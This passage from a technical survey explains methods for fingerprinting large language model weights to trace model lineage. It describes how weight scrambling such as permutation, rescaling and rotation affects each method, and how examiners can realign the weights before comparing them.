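Each entry belongs to a pair of tokens. In $M_a$ it is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, computed straight from the embeddings, without normalisation or position encoding, and added up over the heads. Because tokens have text, the examiner knows which rows of the two models correspond. If a scrambler reorders the residual stream or flips its signs with a matrix $R$, and carries the gains along, the product becomes

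$$(ER^\top)(RW_Q^\top)(W_KR^\top)(RE^\top)=EW_Q^\top W_KE^\top$$

Changes inside the attention heads cancel too, because they act between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ or between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Scaling the whole stream multiplies each product by a constant, which does not affect cosine similarity.

The complete matrix for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have about a billion entries, so the method uses a sample of tokens and a few selected layers. *HuRef* reports that once pretraining has converged, further training barely changes the direction of the weights, taken as one long vector, and the method relies on this. The method can also turn the invariants into a picture. According to Xu and colleagues, it maps them to a vector of Gaussian-distributed numbers, feeds the vector to the image generator StyleGAN2, and verifies the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which allows an owner to show that a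 fingerprint is genuine without revealing the weights. The picture may help a layperson, but it contains no evidence that isn't already in the vector.

On unscrambled models, the products separate derivatives from independent models well. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2-7B with two of its fine-tunes, every product had a similarity of at least 0.988. The highest similarity with any of three independent models was 0.129.

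However, rescaling can change $M_f$ if this product uses the gate matrix $G$, as Zhu and colleagues infer from HuRef's experiments. In a gated MLP, the scrambler rescales rows of $U$ and columns of $D$ but leaves $G$ unchanged, so $DG$ becomes $DC^{-1}G$. Cosine similarity removes the scaling if all the hidden units share one factor, but not if each unit has its own. The factors would cancel if the product used $U$ in place of $G$.

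The choice of tokens is another weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find token sequences that made Llama 2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike. After 100 generations, the similarity of the two feature vectors had risen from 28% to 95%, although neither model had changed. An accuser who chooses the tokens after seeing both models could therefore manufacture a match. An examiner can guard against this by fixing the tokens beforehand.

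### Singular values and eigenvalues of attention products

Other methods multiply weight matrices into products that begin and end at the residual stream, then keep only what does not depend on the stream's coordinates. If a scrambler reorders those coordinates or flips their signs, a product $X$ such as $W_Q^\top W_K$ becomes $RXR^\top$, where $R$ is an orthogonal matrix. This can change the entries of $X$ but not its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions.

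*Ghost in the Transformer* uses this property in a method called GhostSpec. For each layer, the method computes the singular values of $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$. It has to use products because a scrambler can change the singular values of $W_Q$ or $W_V$ alone. It then keeps only the largest values, up to the effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry appreciable weight), and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The distance between layer $i$ of one model and layer $j$ of the other is

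$$d_{ij}=\frac12\sum_{p\in\{QK,VO\}}\frac{1}{r_p}\big\|\hat s^{A}_{p,i}-\hat s^{B}_{p,j}\big\|^2$$

where $\hat s$ is the shortened and rescaled list and $r_p$ its length. If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment algorithm finds the cheapest pairing that keeps the layers in order, with a penalty for each layer it skips. The method finally converts the average distance $\bar d$ along that pairing into a score,

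$$\frac{1}{1+e^{k(\bar d-\tau)}}$$

which equals 0.5 when the distance is exactly $\tau$. Copies of Llama 2-7B with rescaled or permuted weights both scored 0.9761, and its fine-tune Vicuna scored 0.9760. A direct comparison of weights gave the same two copies only 0.5970 and 0.3863. Across 55 pairs of models, *Ghost in the Transformer* reports a best F1 score of 0.9867, where 1 would mean no missed derivatives and no false alarms.

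SELF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it otherwise leaves alone. For any invertible $C$, the matrices $X$ and $CXC^{-1}$ have the same eigenvalues. SELF computes

$$X_\sigma=W_Q^\top W_K,\qquad X_\lambda=W_QW_K^\top$$

and takes the singular values of $X_\sigma$ and the eigenvalues of $X_\lambda$. Changes inside the heads cancel in $X_\sigma$ and turn $X_\lambda$ into $CX_\lambda C^{-1}$, so neither list changes. (Where several query heads share a key head, the method repeats the key head so that the shapes match.) The matrices $AB$ and $BA$ always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which means that SELF in effect records both the singular values and the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$.

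For each of the first eight layers, SELF keeps the 256 largest values in each list and scales the list to norm 1, which gives a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers per model. It then adds up the absolute differences between two models' fingerprints and classifies the models as related if the total is below 24. Zhang and colleagues tested the invariance on OPT-1.3B, a model without RoPE, where any invertible change to queries and keys is allowed. Reordering the stream changed the fingerprint by 0.0049, and changing the heads in all eight layers changed it by 0.0259, both far below the threshold.

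The gap is narrower between models. The most distant relative of Llama 2-7B, a heavily pruned version with 1.3 billion parameters, had a distance of 23.25, while the nearest unrelated model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, had a distance of 34.53. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, 99.6%, on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, so accuracy on new models may be lower.

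### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury compare the entries of $DU$ themselves. Their method first removes a part that trained models have in common. In a network with a residual stream, training gives $DU$ a large component along the identity matrix $I$, usually a negative one. Independent models have this component too, so it says nothing about ancestry. For each layer $\ell$, the method computes

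$$M_\ell=D_\ell U_\ell,\qquad \bar M_\ell=M_\ell-\frac{\operatorname{tr}M_\ell}{d}I,\qquad \phi_\ell=\frac{\operatorname{vec}(\bar M_\ell)}{\|\bar M_\ell\|_F}$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}M_\ell$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M_\ell$. The operator vec lists the entries of a matrix as one long vector, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of that vector. To get the signature $\phi_\ell$, we remove the identity part of $M_\ell$, list the entries of the result as a vector, and scale it to length 1.

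The method then takes the dot product of every signature in model $A$ with every signature in model $B$, giving less weight to layers with an unusually small identity part. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one matching $\pi$ of layers with the highest total. The lineage score is the average cosine over the $L$ matched pairs:

$$\mathcal L(A,B)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\langle\phi_\ell^A,\phi_{\pi(\ell)}^B\big\rangle$$

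Subtracting the identity part reduced the average similarity between independent GPT-2-type models from 0.027 to 0.0015. A test that used only the identity part did worse than guessing.

For Llama 2-7B, Thakur and Khoury report scores of 0.995 for the chat version, 0.996 for Vicuna and 0.336 for CodeLlama. The highest score among seven independent models of the same dimensions was about $4\times10^{-4}$, for OpenLLaMA. The paper's text puts all seven below $5\times10^{-5}$, but its table contradicts this. Two random directions among 16.8 million coordinates have a cosine of about $1/4096$, or 0.0002, so even CodeLlama's 0.336 is far higher than chance would produce.

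### Which changes cancel

The table below applies the replacement rules for each change to the four methods as published. "Not used" means the change affects only weights that the method ignores. The entries for new gains and rotations are derivations, though Zhu and colleagues have also measured how a rotation affects HuRef.

| Change to the suspect model | HuRef | GhostSpec | SELF | Centred signature |
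|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered hidden units | cancels | not used | not used | cancels |
| Hidden units of a gated MLP rescaled by separate factors | remains in $M_f$ | not used | not used | cancels |
| Queries and keys changed inside the heads | cancels | cancels | cancels | not used |
| Values and outputs changed inside the heads | cancels | cancels | not used | not used |
| Residual stream reordered or sign-flipped | cancels | cancels | cancels | remains |
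| New RMSNorm gains, with the next matrices adjusted | remains | remains | remains | remains |
| Residual stream rotated, with new gains | remains | remains | remains | remains |
| Same rotation, after the examiner folds the gains in both models | cancels | cancels | cancels | remains |

The centred signature fails if a scrambler merely reorders the residual stream, as both Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues describe. A permutation $Q$ of the stream turns $M$ into $QMQ^\top$, which moves the entries, so the cosine similarity between the new and old matrices drops sharply. Thakur and Khoury rely on learned gains to prevent rotations of the stream, but a scrambler can still permute the stream by reordering the gains to match. Their method is therefore invariant to changes within the MLP but not to permutations of the stream.

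### The laundering tests

Thakur and Khoury tested their method on the changes it does cancel, which they call checkpoint laundering. They trained two small residual MLPs, each with 16 layers and a residual stream of 48 coordinates, and made 15 descendants of each by fine-tuning, adding noise, pruning and quantization. These descendants gave 30 related pairs, while 16 independent models and six distilled students gave 22 unrelated pairs. They then reordered the hidden units, rescaled them by factors between 0.1 and 10, or did both.

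They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Unscrambled | Reordered | Rescaled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred signature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Aligned Frobenius distance | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distance between singular values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

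The aligned Frobenius distance matches whole layers and measures how much their weights differ. It does not match the hidden units inside a layer, so reordering them reduces its performance to chance. An AUROC of 0 is worse than chance and means that every related pair ranked below every unrelated pair. Rescaling can cause this by making a true descendant's weights much larger or smaller than its parent's. The centred signature still had an AUROC of 1.0 after both reordering and rescaling, followed by five more epochs of fine-tuning. A method that first aligns the hidden units also stayed at 1.0 throughout, but it took 76 times as long on GPT-2-type models.

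Reordering has the same effect on models much larger than the tiny ones in this benchmark. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in the chat version of Llama 2-7B and in derivatives of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The weight cosine fell by 0.993 for the Llama 2 chat model and by between 0.934 and 0.949 for the others, while their own score changed by less than $10^{-7}$ in every case. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the shuffled chat model's cosine with Llama 2 was at most 0.007. OpenLLaMA, which is unrelated to Llama 2, had 0.089, so a direct comparison of weights would have placed it closer to Llama 2 than the chat model was.

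These results confirm the algebra, which guarantees them apart from rounding error. They cannot show how the score behaves under untested changes, such as reordering the stream or using new gains.

### New gains and rotations

A scrambler can defeat the centred signature without a rotation, by changing only the normalisation gains and the matrices that read from the normalisation. If $\Gamma$ and $\Gamma'$ hold the old and new gains before an MLP, the scrambler compensates by replacing $U$ with $U\Gamma\Gamma'^{-1}$ and treating $G$ in the same way. The product $DU$ becomes $DU\Gamma\Gamma'^{-1}$. If the scrambler flips the sign of a random half of the gains, half the columns of $DU$ change sign, and their contributions to the dot product with the original nearly cancel those of the other half. In a model with 4,096 coordinates and columns of similar length, the cosine would fall from 1 to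 about 0.02. This figure is calculated rather than measured.

Combining new gains with a rotation lowers the similarities further. Zhu and colleagues applied this combination to Llama 2-7B and two of its fine-tunes, then recomputed HuRef's products. For vicuna-7b-v1.5, the similarity of $M_a$ to the original fell from 1.0 to 0.155, that of $M_b$ from 0.988 to 0.093, and that of $M_f$ from 0.992 to 0.098. Even the rotated copy of Llama 2-7B scored only between 0.077 and 0.101. The three independent models had values of 0.088 to 0.129 for $M_a$, so that product no longer separates Llama 2-7B and its fine-tunes from independent models.

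The other two products retain a slight difference. They lie between 0.07 and 0.11 for the rotated models and reach at most 0.04 for the independent ones. A possible reason is visible in the formulas. With the replacement rules for a rotated copy, the products become

$$\begin{aligned}
M_a'&=E\,(R^\top\Gamma'^{-1}R)\,\Gamma\,W_Q^\top W_K\,\Gamma\,(R^\top\Gamma'^{-1}R)\,E^\top\\
M_b'&=E\,(R^\top\Gamma'^{-1}R)\,\Gamma\,W_V^\top W_O^\top E^\top
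\end{aligned}$$

The factor $R^\top\Gamma'^{-1}R$, which mixes the coordinates, appears twice in $M_a'$ but only once each in $M_b'$ and $M_f'$, which have the same form. (Zhu and colleagues include an extra gain factor in $M_b'$ and $M_f'$ that does not follow from their own table of replacements, but the products change with or without it.) If all the new gains are 1, the mixing factor becomes the identity and the rotation cancels. Uneven gains therefore cause the damage to HuRef, and the examiner can read them in the suspect's file and remove them.

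What follows is a derivation, not a published test. Let the examiner fold the gains in both models, replacing every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $\hat W=W\Gamma$. For the rotated copy this gives

$$\hat W'=(W\Gamma R^\top\Gamma'^{-1})\,\Gamma'=\hat WR^\top$$

The scrambler's choice of gains has disappeared, and only the rotation is left. The products of the copy are now

$$\begin{aligned}
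E'\hat W_Q'^\top\hat W_K'E'^\top&=E\hat W_Q^\top\hat W_KE^\top\\
\hat W_Q'^\top\hat W_K'&=R\,(\hat W_Q^\top\hat W_K)\,R^\top\\
D'\hat U'&=R\,(D\hat U)\,R^\top
\end{aligned}$$

Folding therefore repairs every entry of HuRef's $M_a$, because the embedding matrix rotates with the rest of the model. The same is true of $M_b$ and $M_f$. Folding also repairs GhostSpec and SELF, since $X$ and $RXR^\top$ have the same singular values and eigenvalues. For models with LayerNorm, the examiner would also have to move the mean subtraction into the earlier matrices.

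Folding is not enough for the centred signature. Two coordinates show why. Rotating one simple matrix by 45 degrees gives

$$R\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}R^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have trace zero, so there is no identity part to subtract, and their cosine is 0. For a matrix of any size, the average of $R\bar MR^\top$ over all rotations is $\tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\bar M}{d}I$, which is zero because the method has removed the trace. A random rotation therefore lowers the expected score of an exact copy to that of an unrelated model. Rotation does not change the spectrum (the singular values or eigenvalues). In the example, both matrices have eigenvalues 1 and −1, and both singular values of each matrix are 1. An examiner could therefore use the spectrum of $D\hat U$ instead of its entries as a fingerprint that also would not change under rotation.

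### What comparing only spectra costs

Comparing only singular values discards much more information than is necessary to make the comparison unaffected by rotation. In Llama 2-7B, the matrices $D\hat U$ of all 32 layers contain about 537 million numbers, and a rotation of the stream has only 8.4 million adjustable angles. About 528 million independent quantities could in principle remain available for comparison, but the singular values provide only 131,072 of them.

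The type of information lost matters more than the amount. Two independent 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of random numbers with the same spread have a cosine similarity near zero, but their ordered lists of singular values are almost identical. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, the distribution of these values depends only on the matrix's shape and the spread of its entries. The random starting weights, which make two models independent, therefore have little effect on the singular values. Differences between models' singular values must come mostly from training, and independent developers can use similar data and settings.

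Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2-type models provide some evidence of this. The independent models shared an architecture and a data set, and a distance between singular values achieved an AUROC of only 0.73 even without scrambling, while the centred signature achieved 1.0 on the same pairs. Pruning may explain part of the weak result, because deleting weights also changes the singular values of true descendants. But on the small MLPs, singular values separated the unscrambled models perfectly.

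GhostSpec gave the unrelated OPT-6.7B a score of 0.5025 against Llama 2-7B, almost exactly the midpoint of its scale. SELF's results depend on which layers and matrices the examiner uses. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the nearest unrelated pair and the most distant related pair, and found it was 11.28 for queries and keys in the first eight layers. The gap was −10.34 with the last eight layers, and −8.05 with values and outputs in place of queries and keys. A negative gap means that at least one unrelated pair appeared closer than a related pair, so no threshold could separate the two groups correctly.

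Spectra can nevertheless separate model families using only eight numbers per model. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, used only the singular values of the gate matrix $G$. They computed one number per layer, measuring how evenly the total is spread across the 128 largest values, and averaged these within each of eight stretches of the model's depth. Their similarity score is the squared correlation between two models' lists of averages. It was at least 0.97 for nine related pairs and at least 0.91 for six pairs involving pruning, quantization or distillation, but at most 0.23 for 14 unrelated pairs. All the unrelated pairs came from different families or architectures, which makes them easier to tell apart than two models built to the same recipe.

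The gate matrix is also a good choice because a scrambler cannot rescale its rows in a model with SiLU, so the examiner needs no second matrix to cancel a scale. If the examiner folds the gains first, no change in the table affects the singular values of $\hat G$. The published fingerprint of He and colleagues omits this folding step, so it would change with the gains.

An examiner can also recover some of the information that spectra lose. The same rotation acts on every layer, so it does not change the dot product between the matrices $D\hat U$ of any two layers in a model. For 32 layers, this gives 528 numbers, including each layer's product with itself, that describe how the layers lie relative to one another. No test is available of how well these numbers distinguish derivatives from unrelated models.

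HuRef's folded products lose much less information, because tokens provide fixed coordinates in which the examiner can compare individual entries. However, the products depend on both models having related embeddings for the same tokens. A developer who replaces the tokenizer and trains a new embedding matrix removes that common reference, even if every later layer came from the original model. The spectra of individual layers are still usable then, because they do not involve the embedding.

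## Undoing the changes before comparing weights

An examiner can also estimate how a scrambler rearranged the suspect model, reverse the rearrangement and compare the weights entry by entry. Researchers call this aligning the weights. Alignment keeps the information that a list of singular values discards, and it shows which coordinates, units and layers of the two models correspond. But the examiner has to estimate the rearrangement separately for each pair of models, and the estimate can be wrong.

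### Matching hidden units

To undo a reordering of hidden units, the examiner scores every pair of units, one from each model, and looks for the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. This is the assignment problem. Although $n$ units have $n!$ possible matchings, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time proportional to $n^3$.

In the two-unit MLP, let the score of a pair be the dot product of the units' rows in $U$ and $U'$ plus the product of their entries in $D$ and $D'$:

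$$S=UU'^\top+D^\top D'=\begin{pmatrix}3&9\\11&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Matching the units in order gives 3 + 3 = 6, and matching them crosswise gives 9 + 11 = 20. The crosswise matching has the higher total, and it is the correct one. Swapping the units back raises the cosine similarity of the weights from 0.3 to 1.

The problem is harder in a network whose layers feed directly into one another, because reordering one layer's units also reorders the columns of the next matrix. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proves that finding the best set of matchings is NP-hard for more than two weight matrices, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Its algorithm holds all the matchings fixed except one, solves the assignment problem for that one, and repeats this for other layers until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes, but it may not find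 the best set of matchings.

In a transformer, the hidden units of different layers interact only through the residual stream. So once the examiner knows how the stream's coordinates correspond between the two models, matching each layer's hidden units is a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly.

Ainsworth and colleagues designed their method for merging independently trained models, not for tracing. After aligning two independently trained image classifiers, they could average the weights without raising the loss, so a successful merge after alignment is not evidence of common descent. Searching for the best matching also makes unrelated models look a little more similar. For random hidden units with the dimensions of Llama 2-7B, the calculated increase in average cosine similarity is at most about 0.04. An examiner should still run the same search on unrelated models before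 choosing a threshold.

Thakur and Khoury compared their score with a slower alignment method, a version of the method above that also corrects for rescaling. The GPT-2-type models in that comparison had only about 30 million parameters, and the computation needed for matching grows with the cube of the layer's width.

### Matching residual coordinates through tokens

AWM, which Zeng and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026, aligns the residual stream without matching hidden units. It starts from the embedding matrix $E$, in which each column holds the values of one residual coordinate for every token. If a scrambler reorders the stream's coordinates or flips their signs, this only reorders the columns of $E$ or flips their signs, and the tokens' text still identifies the rows.

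The method keeps only the tokens that both vocabularies contain and computes the cosine similarity between every column of the reference embedding and every column of the suspect embedding. Suppose that the stream has three coordinates and the cosines are as follows, with a row for each reference column and a column for each suspect column:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&-0.97&0.05\\0.95&0.03&-0.04\\0.01&0.06&0.98\end{pmatrix}$$

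The method then solves the assignment problem on the absolute values. The best matching puts reference coordinate 1 with suspect coordinate 2, 2 with 1, and 3 with 3, for a total of 0.97 + 0.95 + 0.98 = 2.90. The next best of the six possible matchings totals only 1.06. The chosen cosines are negative, positive and positive, so the scrambler swapped the first two coordinates and reversed the sign of one of them.

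Without the absolute values, the correct matching would total 0.96, and the algorithm would choose a wrong one that totals 1.06.

To undo the change, the examiner swaps the first and second columns of the suspect's $W_Q$ and $W_K$, then reverses the sign of the new first column in each matrix. Overall scaling of the stream does not affect the matching.

In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, about 100 shared tokens were enough to match the columns. If unrelated columns behave like random vectors, their cosines over 100 tokens are typically about 0.1, while the cosine of a true match stays close to 1 in a lightly trained derivative. AWM can therefore compare models whose tokenizers share few tokens.

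### Scoring the realigned matrices

The scrambler may also have rotated the queries and keys inside the heads. AWM does not estimate these rotations. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for two matrices that ignores rotation and overall scale. Let $X$ be the transpose of $W_Q$, so that it has one row for each residual coordinate, and let $K_X=XX^\top$ be the table of dot products between its rows. With $Y$ for the other model and $H=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts means,

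$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_XHK_YH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_XHK_XH)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_YHK_YH)}}$$

If a scrambler replaces $W_Q$ with $TW_Q$, where $T$ is any orthogonal matrix, $K_X = W_Q^\top W_Q$ stays the same because $T^\top T = I$. AWM computes the score for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in every layer and averages the absolute values. If the models have different numbers of layers, it solves another assignment problem to pair the layers.

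Ordinary CKA gives unrelated matrices a score well above zero. The diagonal of $K_X$ contains each row's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so any two such tables look somewhat alike. For two independent square matrices of random numbers, the expected score is about 0.5. AWM uses an unbiased version that sets the diagonals to zero and corrects for the remaining bias, which lowers the expected score for unrelated matrices to about 0. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, this made the gap between derived and unrelated pairs about 19 times as wide, measured in standard deviations of the unrelated scores.

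Two permitted changes can still lower AWM's score. The stretches that RoPE permits inside the heads alter $K_X$ because they are not rotations. An examiner who has already realigned the stream can avoid this problem by comparing the entries of $W_Q^\top W_K$, where the stretches cancel. New RMSNorm gains also alter the columns of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the examiner should fold the gains into these weights in both models before scoring.

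### AWM's benchmark

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 90 unrelated pairs of models and 60 derived pairs, ten for each of six methods: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, extension to images or sound, and upcycling (building a larger model from a smaller one by giving each layer several alternative MLPs). AWM separated derived from unrelated pairs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. HuRef reached 0.957, losing most of its accuracy on continued pretraining and pruning, and REEF, which compares activations, reached 0.778.

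Among models with about 7 billion parameters, the unrelated pairs had a mean similarity of 0.49% and a maximum of 1.5%. Among those with about 13 billion, the mean was 0.26% and the maximum was 0.8%. HuRef's means on the same pairs were 3.56% and 2.17%. The 90 pairs come from only 20 models, ten of each size, so they are less varied than 90 pairs of entirely different models would be. The whole computation for a pair takes less than 30 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card.

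Most derived models scored far above the unrelated ones. Eight descendants of Llama 2-7B scored between 96.79% and 99.99%. Although the AUROC was perfect, one derived model, the heavily pruned Llama 3.2-1B, scored much closer to the unrelated ones. Zeng and colleagues report how many standard deviations each derived pair lies from the unrelated average, which for Llama 3.2-1B implies a similarity of only about 4%. The next lowest derived model had about 30%. A 5% threshold would have missed Llama 3.2-1B, even though no unrelated pair scored near 5%.

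The benchmark also includes scrambled copies of five models, and AWM gave every copy a similarity of 100%. Despite its name, the "orthogonal transformation" test does not cover rotations of the residual stream. In the theory behind the test, the orthogonal matrix multiplies $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from the left and so mixes their rows, which belong to the attention heads. CKA cancels this mixing by construction. A rotation of the residual stream mixes the columns, and Zeng and colleagues left it out because they believed that RMSNorm's gains prevent it.

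### Recovering a rotation

Column matching fails if the scrambler has rotated the residual stream. Each column of the suspect embedding is then a mixture of many reference columns and not a copy of one. Suppose that two embedding columns are perpendicular and equally long, and the scrambler turns them by 45 degrees. The cosines become

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0.71\\-0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

Both possible matchings now total 1.42, so the examiner has no basis for choosing between them. For a random rotation of 4,096 coordinates, a typical cosine would be about 1/64, and the best match for a column would have a cosine of only about 0.06. The Hungarian algorithm would still return a matching, but realigning with it would make an exact copy look like an unrelated model.

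The examiner can instead look for the rotation itself. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks which orthogonal matrix $R$ brings one set of vectors closest to another:

$$\min_{R}\ \|E'-ER^\top\|_F^2$$

Here $E$ and $E'$ contain only the shared tokens. Expanding the square shows that the examiner must maximise the sum of the products of corresponding entries in $R$ and $M=E'^\top E$. The solution comes directly from the singular value decomposition of $M$, which writes it as $Y\Sigma Z^\top$ with orthogonal $Y$ and $Z$ and a diagonal $\Sigma$ of singular values:

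$$\hat R=YZ^\top$$

For an exact rotated copy, $M=R\,(E^\top E)$. The factor in brackets is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are all positive if the shared tokens' embeddings span all $d$ dimensions. The formula then returns exactly $R$. Spanning all $d$ dimensions requires at least $d$ shared tokens, so 100 tokens are no longer enough. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is ample, since its embeddings contain 131 million numbers from which to estimate 8.4 million angles.

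Fine-tuning adds a matrix $N$ to the embedding, so $E'=(E+N)R^\top$ and $M=R\,(E+N)^\top E$. The estimate is $R$ times the one the examiner would have obtained from the same fine-tune without rotation. The rotation therefore does not make the estimate less accurate, and tests on unrotated models also show how well Procrustes works on rotated ones.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) tests the Procrustes estimate by adding random noise to the embedding of Llama 3.2-3B. A score of 1 means the estimate matches the correct answer exactly. With noise as large as the embedding values, the estimate still scored 0.992. The same noise reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, from 54.1% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give. With three times as much noise, the estimate scored 0.931.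 These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because fine-tuning does not change weights at random.

Procrustes returns the best-fitting rotation even for unrelated models, and independent models may arrange tokens of similar meaning in similar ways, so a good fit to the embeddings is weak evidence that one model derives from the other. The examiner therefore needs to test the estimated rotation on matrices that were not used to compute it, such as the MLP products. After folding the gains, the examiner can compute $\hat R^\top(D'\hat U')\hat R$ and compare it with $D\hat U$ using Thakur and Khoury's centred signature. Undoing the rotation would remove that signature's main weakness. The algebra supports this combination, but the published experiments do not include it.

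### A reconstruction with a p-value

MDIR, the method of Zhang and Goldstein, uses Procrustes to produce a p-value, a bound on how often unrelated models would match this well by chance. It computes $\hat R$ from the shared tokens and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the permutation $P$ closest to it. The strength of the match is

$$c=\max_P\operatorname{tr}(P\hat R^\top),\qquad p\le n!\,e^{-c^2/2}$$

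where $n$ is the number of residual coordinates. If the models are independent, $\hat R$ should behave like a random rotation, whose trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is close to a standard normal variable whatever the size of $n$. The exponential limits the chance of a large trace for one permutation, and the factor $n!$ allows for the choice among all of them.

For a model with 896 coordinates, the bound falls below 1 only when $c$ exceeds about 102. An unchanged copy has $c=896$. The bound is an approximation for large $n$, and the proof that $\hat R$ is uniformly random assumes that one of the two embeddings consists of fresh random numbers, which a trained model's embedding does not.

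Zhang and Goldstein argue that training preserves the coordinates set by the random starting weights. Rotating the whole stream does not change the loss, so the gradient never points in that direction and plain gradient descent does not rotate the model. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each weight separately, so the argument does not apply to it exactly. To test the argument, they trained four 291-million-parameter models using two sets of starting weights and two data sets. Only models with the same starting weights matched significantly, and sharing training data made no difference.

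Zhang and Goldstein replaced the tokenizer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They removed the model's embedding, which has 896 coordinates, and trained a new one starting from zeros while continuing to train the inherited layers.

| Training tokens (billions) | Strength of match $c$ | Coordinates matched correctly | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | 110 | not significant |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 828 | $10^{-4750}$ |
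| 4.82 | 254.6 | 896 | $10^{-11813}$ |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 896 | $10^{-20806}$ |

The new embedding had to work with layers that still used the old coordinates, so training aligned it with those coordinates. Replacing the embedding therefore removes the common reference only temporarily, if the developer keeps the later layers and trains long enough for the model to work well.

On LeafBench, MDIR classified every pair correctly, and any threshold between 0.001 and $10^{-125105}$ would have given the same result. MDIR can also identify inherited layers by applying the same steps to the value matrices of every pair of layers. It found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by Mistral-7B's last 24, as SOLAR's developers had stated. For Llama 3.2-1B, the hard case for AWM, the p-value was $10^{-6918}$, and MDIR identified which 16 of Llama 3.1-8B's 32 layers Meta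 had kept.

These p-values measure closeness to a permutation, so a general rotation can hide a copy from the embedding test. If the scrambler chose the rotation at random, $\hat R$ is a random rotation, which is also the test's null hypothesis for independent models. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that a non-significant result here does not rule out a relationship. The examiner then has to apply $\hat R$ to the later layers and look for a match there. The MLP is the best place to look, because a scrambler can reorder and rescale its hidden units but cannot rotate them. A copy should therefore show a clear permutation of hidden units after the examiner undoes the stream's rotation.

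An even simpler change defeats the embedding test as published. If the scrambler reverses the sign of every residual coordinate, $\hat R$ becomes $-I$, and the best permutation has a trace of 0. Taking absolute values, as AWM does, would fix this. The examiner would then have to multiply the bound by $2^n$ to allow for the choice of signs, but this factor is small compared with $n!$.

### Rotated models after further training

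*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where alignment stops working. Its method is meant to let users run a language model on someone else's server without revealing their text. The user privately fine-tunes a public model, rotates its residual stream by a secret matrix, and uploads the layers but not the embedding or output matrix. The server receives the text only as rotated embeddings. To read it, the server's operator would have to recover the rotation by comparing the uploaded layers with the public model.

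The researchers tried two ways of undoing the changes. The Procrustes attack uses $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from a single layer. Because the user has also rotated the inside of each head, the attack must estimate two unknown rotations, improving each in turn. The Gram-matrix attack uses the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, in which the head rotations cancel, and searches by gradient descent for one rotation of the residual stream that fits all the layers.

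Both attacks became less effective as fine-tuning went on. In the fine-tuned models with the lowest validation loss, the Gram-matrix attack identified at most 1.3% of tokens on the first guess, and the Procrustes attack identified none.

The researchers' changes to the architecture give little reason to dismiss this result. They replaced RMSNorm's separate gains with a single number, and in GPT-2 they also replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm. After pretraining, the modified models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was within 2% of the originals'. An ordinary Llama-type model takes the same form once an examiner has folded its gains.

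The more important difference is that the server operator does not have the embedding matrix. A complete open-weight release has to include one, so an examiner can compute the rotation directly with the Procrustes formula instead of searching for it from the layers alone.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues also fine-tuned at an unusually high learning rate to move the weights far from the public ones. The rate was $10^{-3}$, more than three times the peak rate in their pretraining runs. Even without rotation, comparing the fine-tuned embeddings of Llama 3.2-1B with the public ones identified only 14.3% of tokens at the first guess. The fine-tuning therefore caused much of the loss of accuracy, and the rotation added to it.

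Recovering tokens is harder than establishing descent. The operator needs an accurate rotation to identify a token, but an examiner can establish descent by combining weak agreement across millions of weights. The experiments did not measure whether the fine-tuned layers still resembled the public model more than an unrelated one.

The result matters most when a suspect model has no comparable embedding, such as when a developer has reused a language model's layers for data other than text. The examiner would then face the same search as the server operator. Gradient descent can fail to find the right rotation even if the weights contain enough information to determine it, so a failed alignment would not show that the models are independent. The examiner could still compare singular values, although heavy fine-tuning would change them too.

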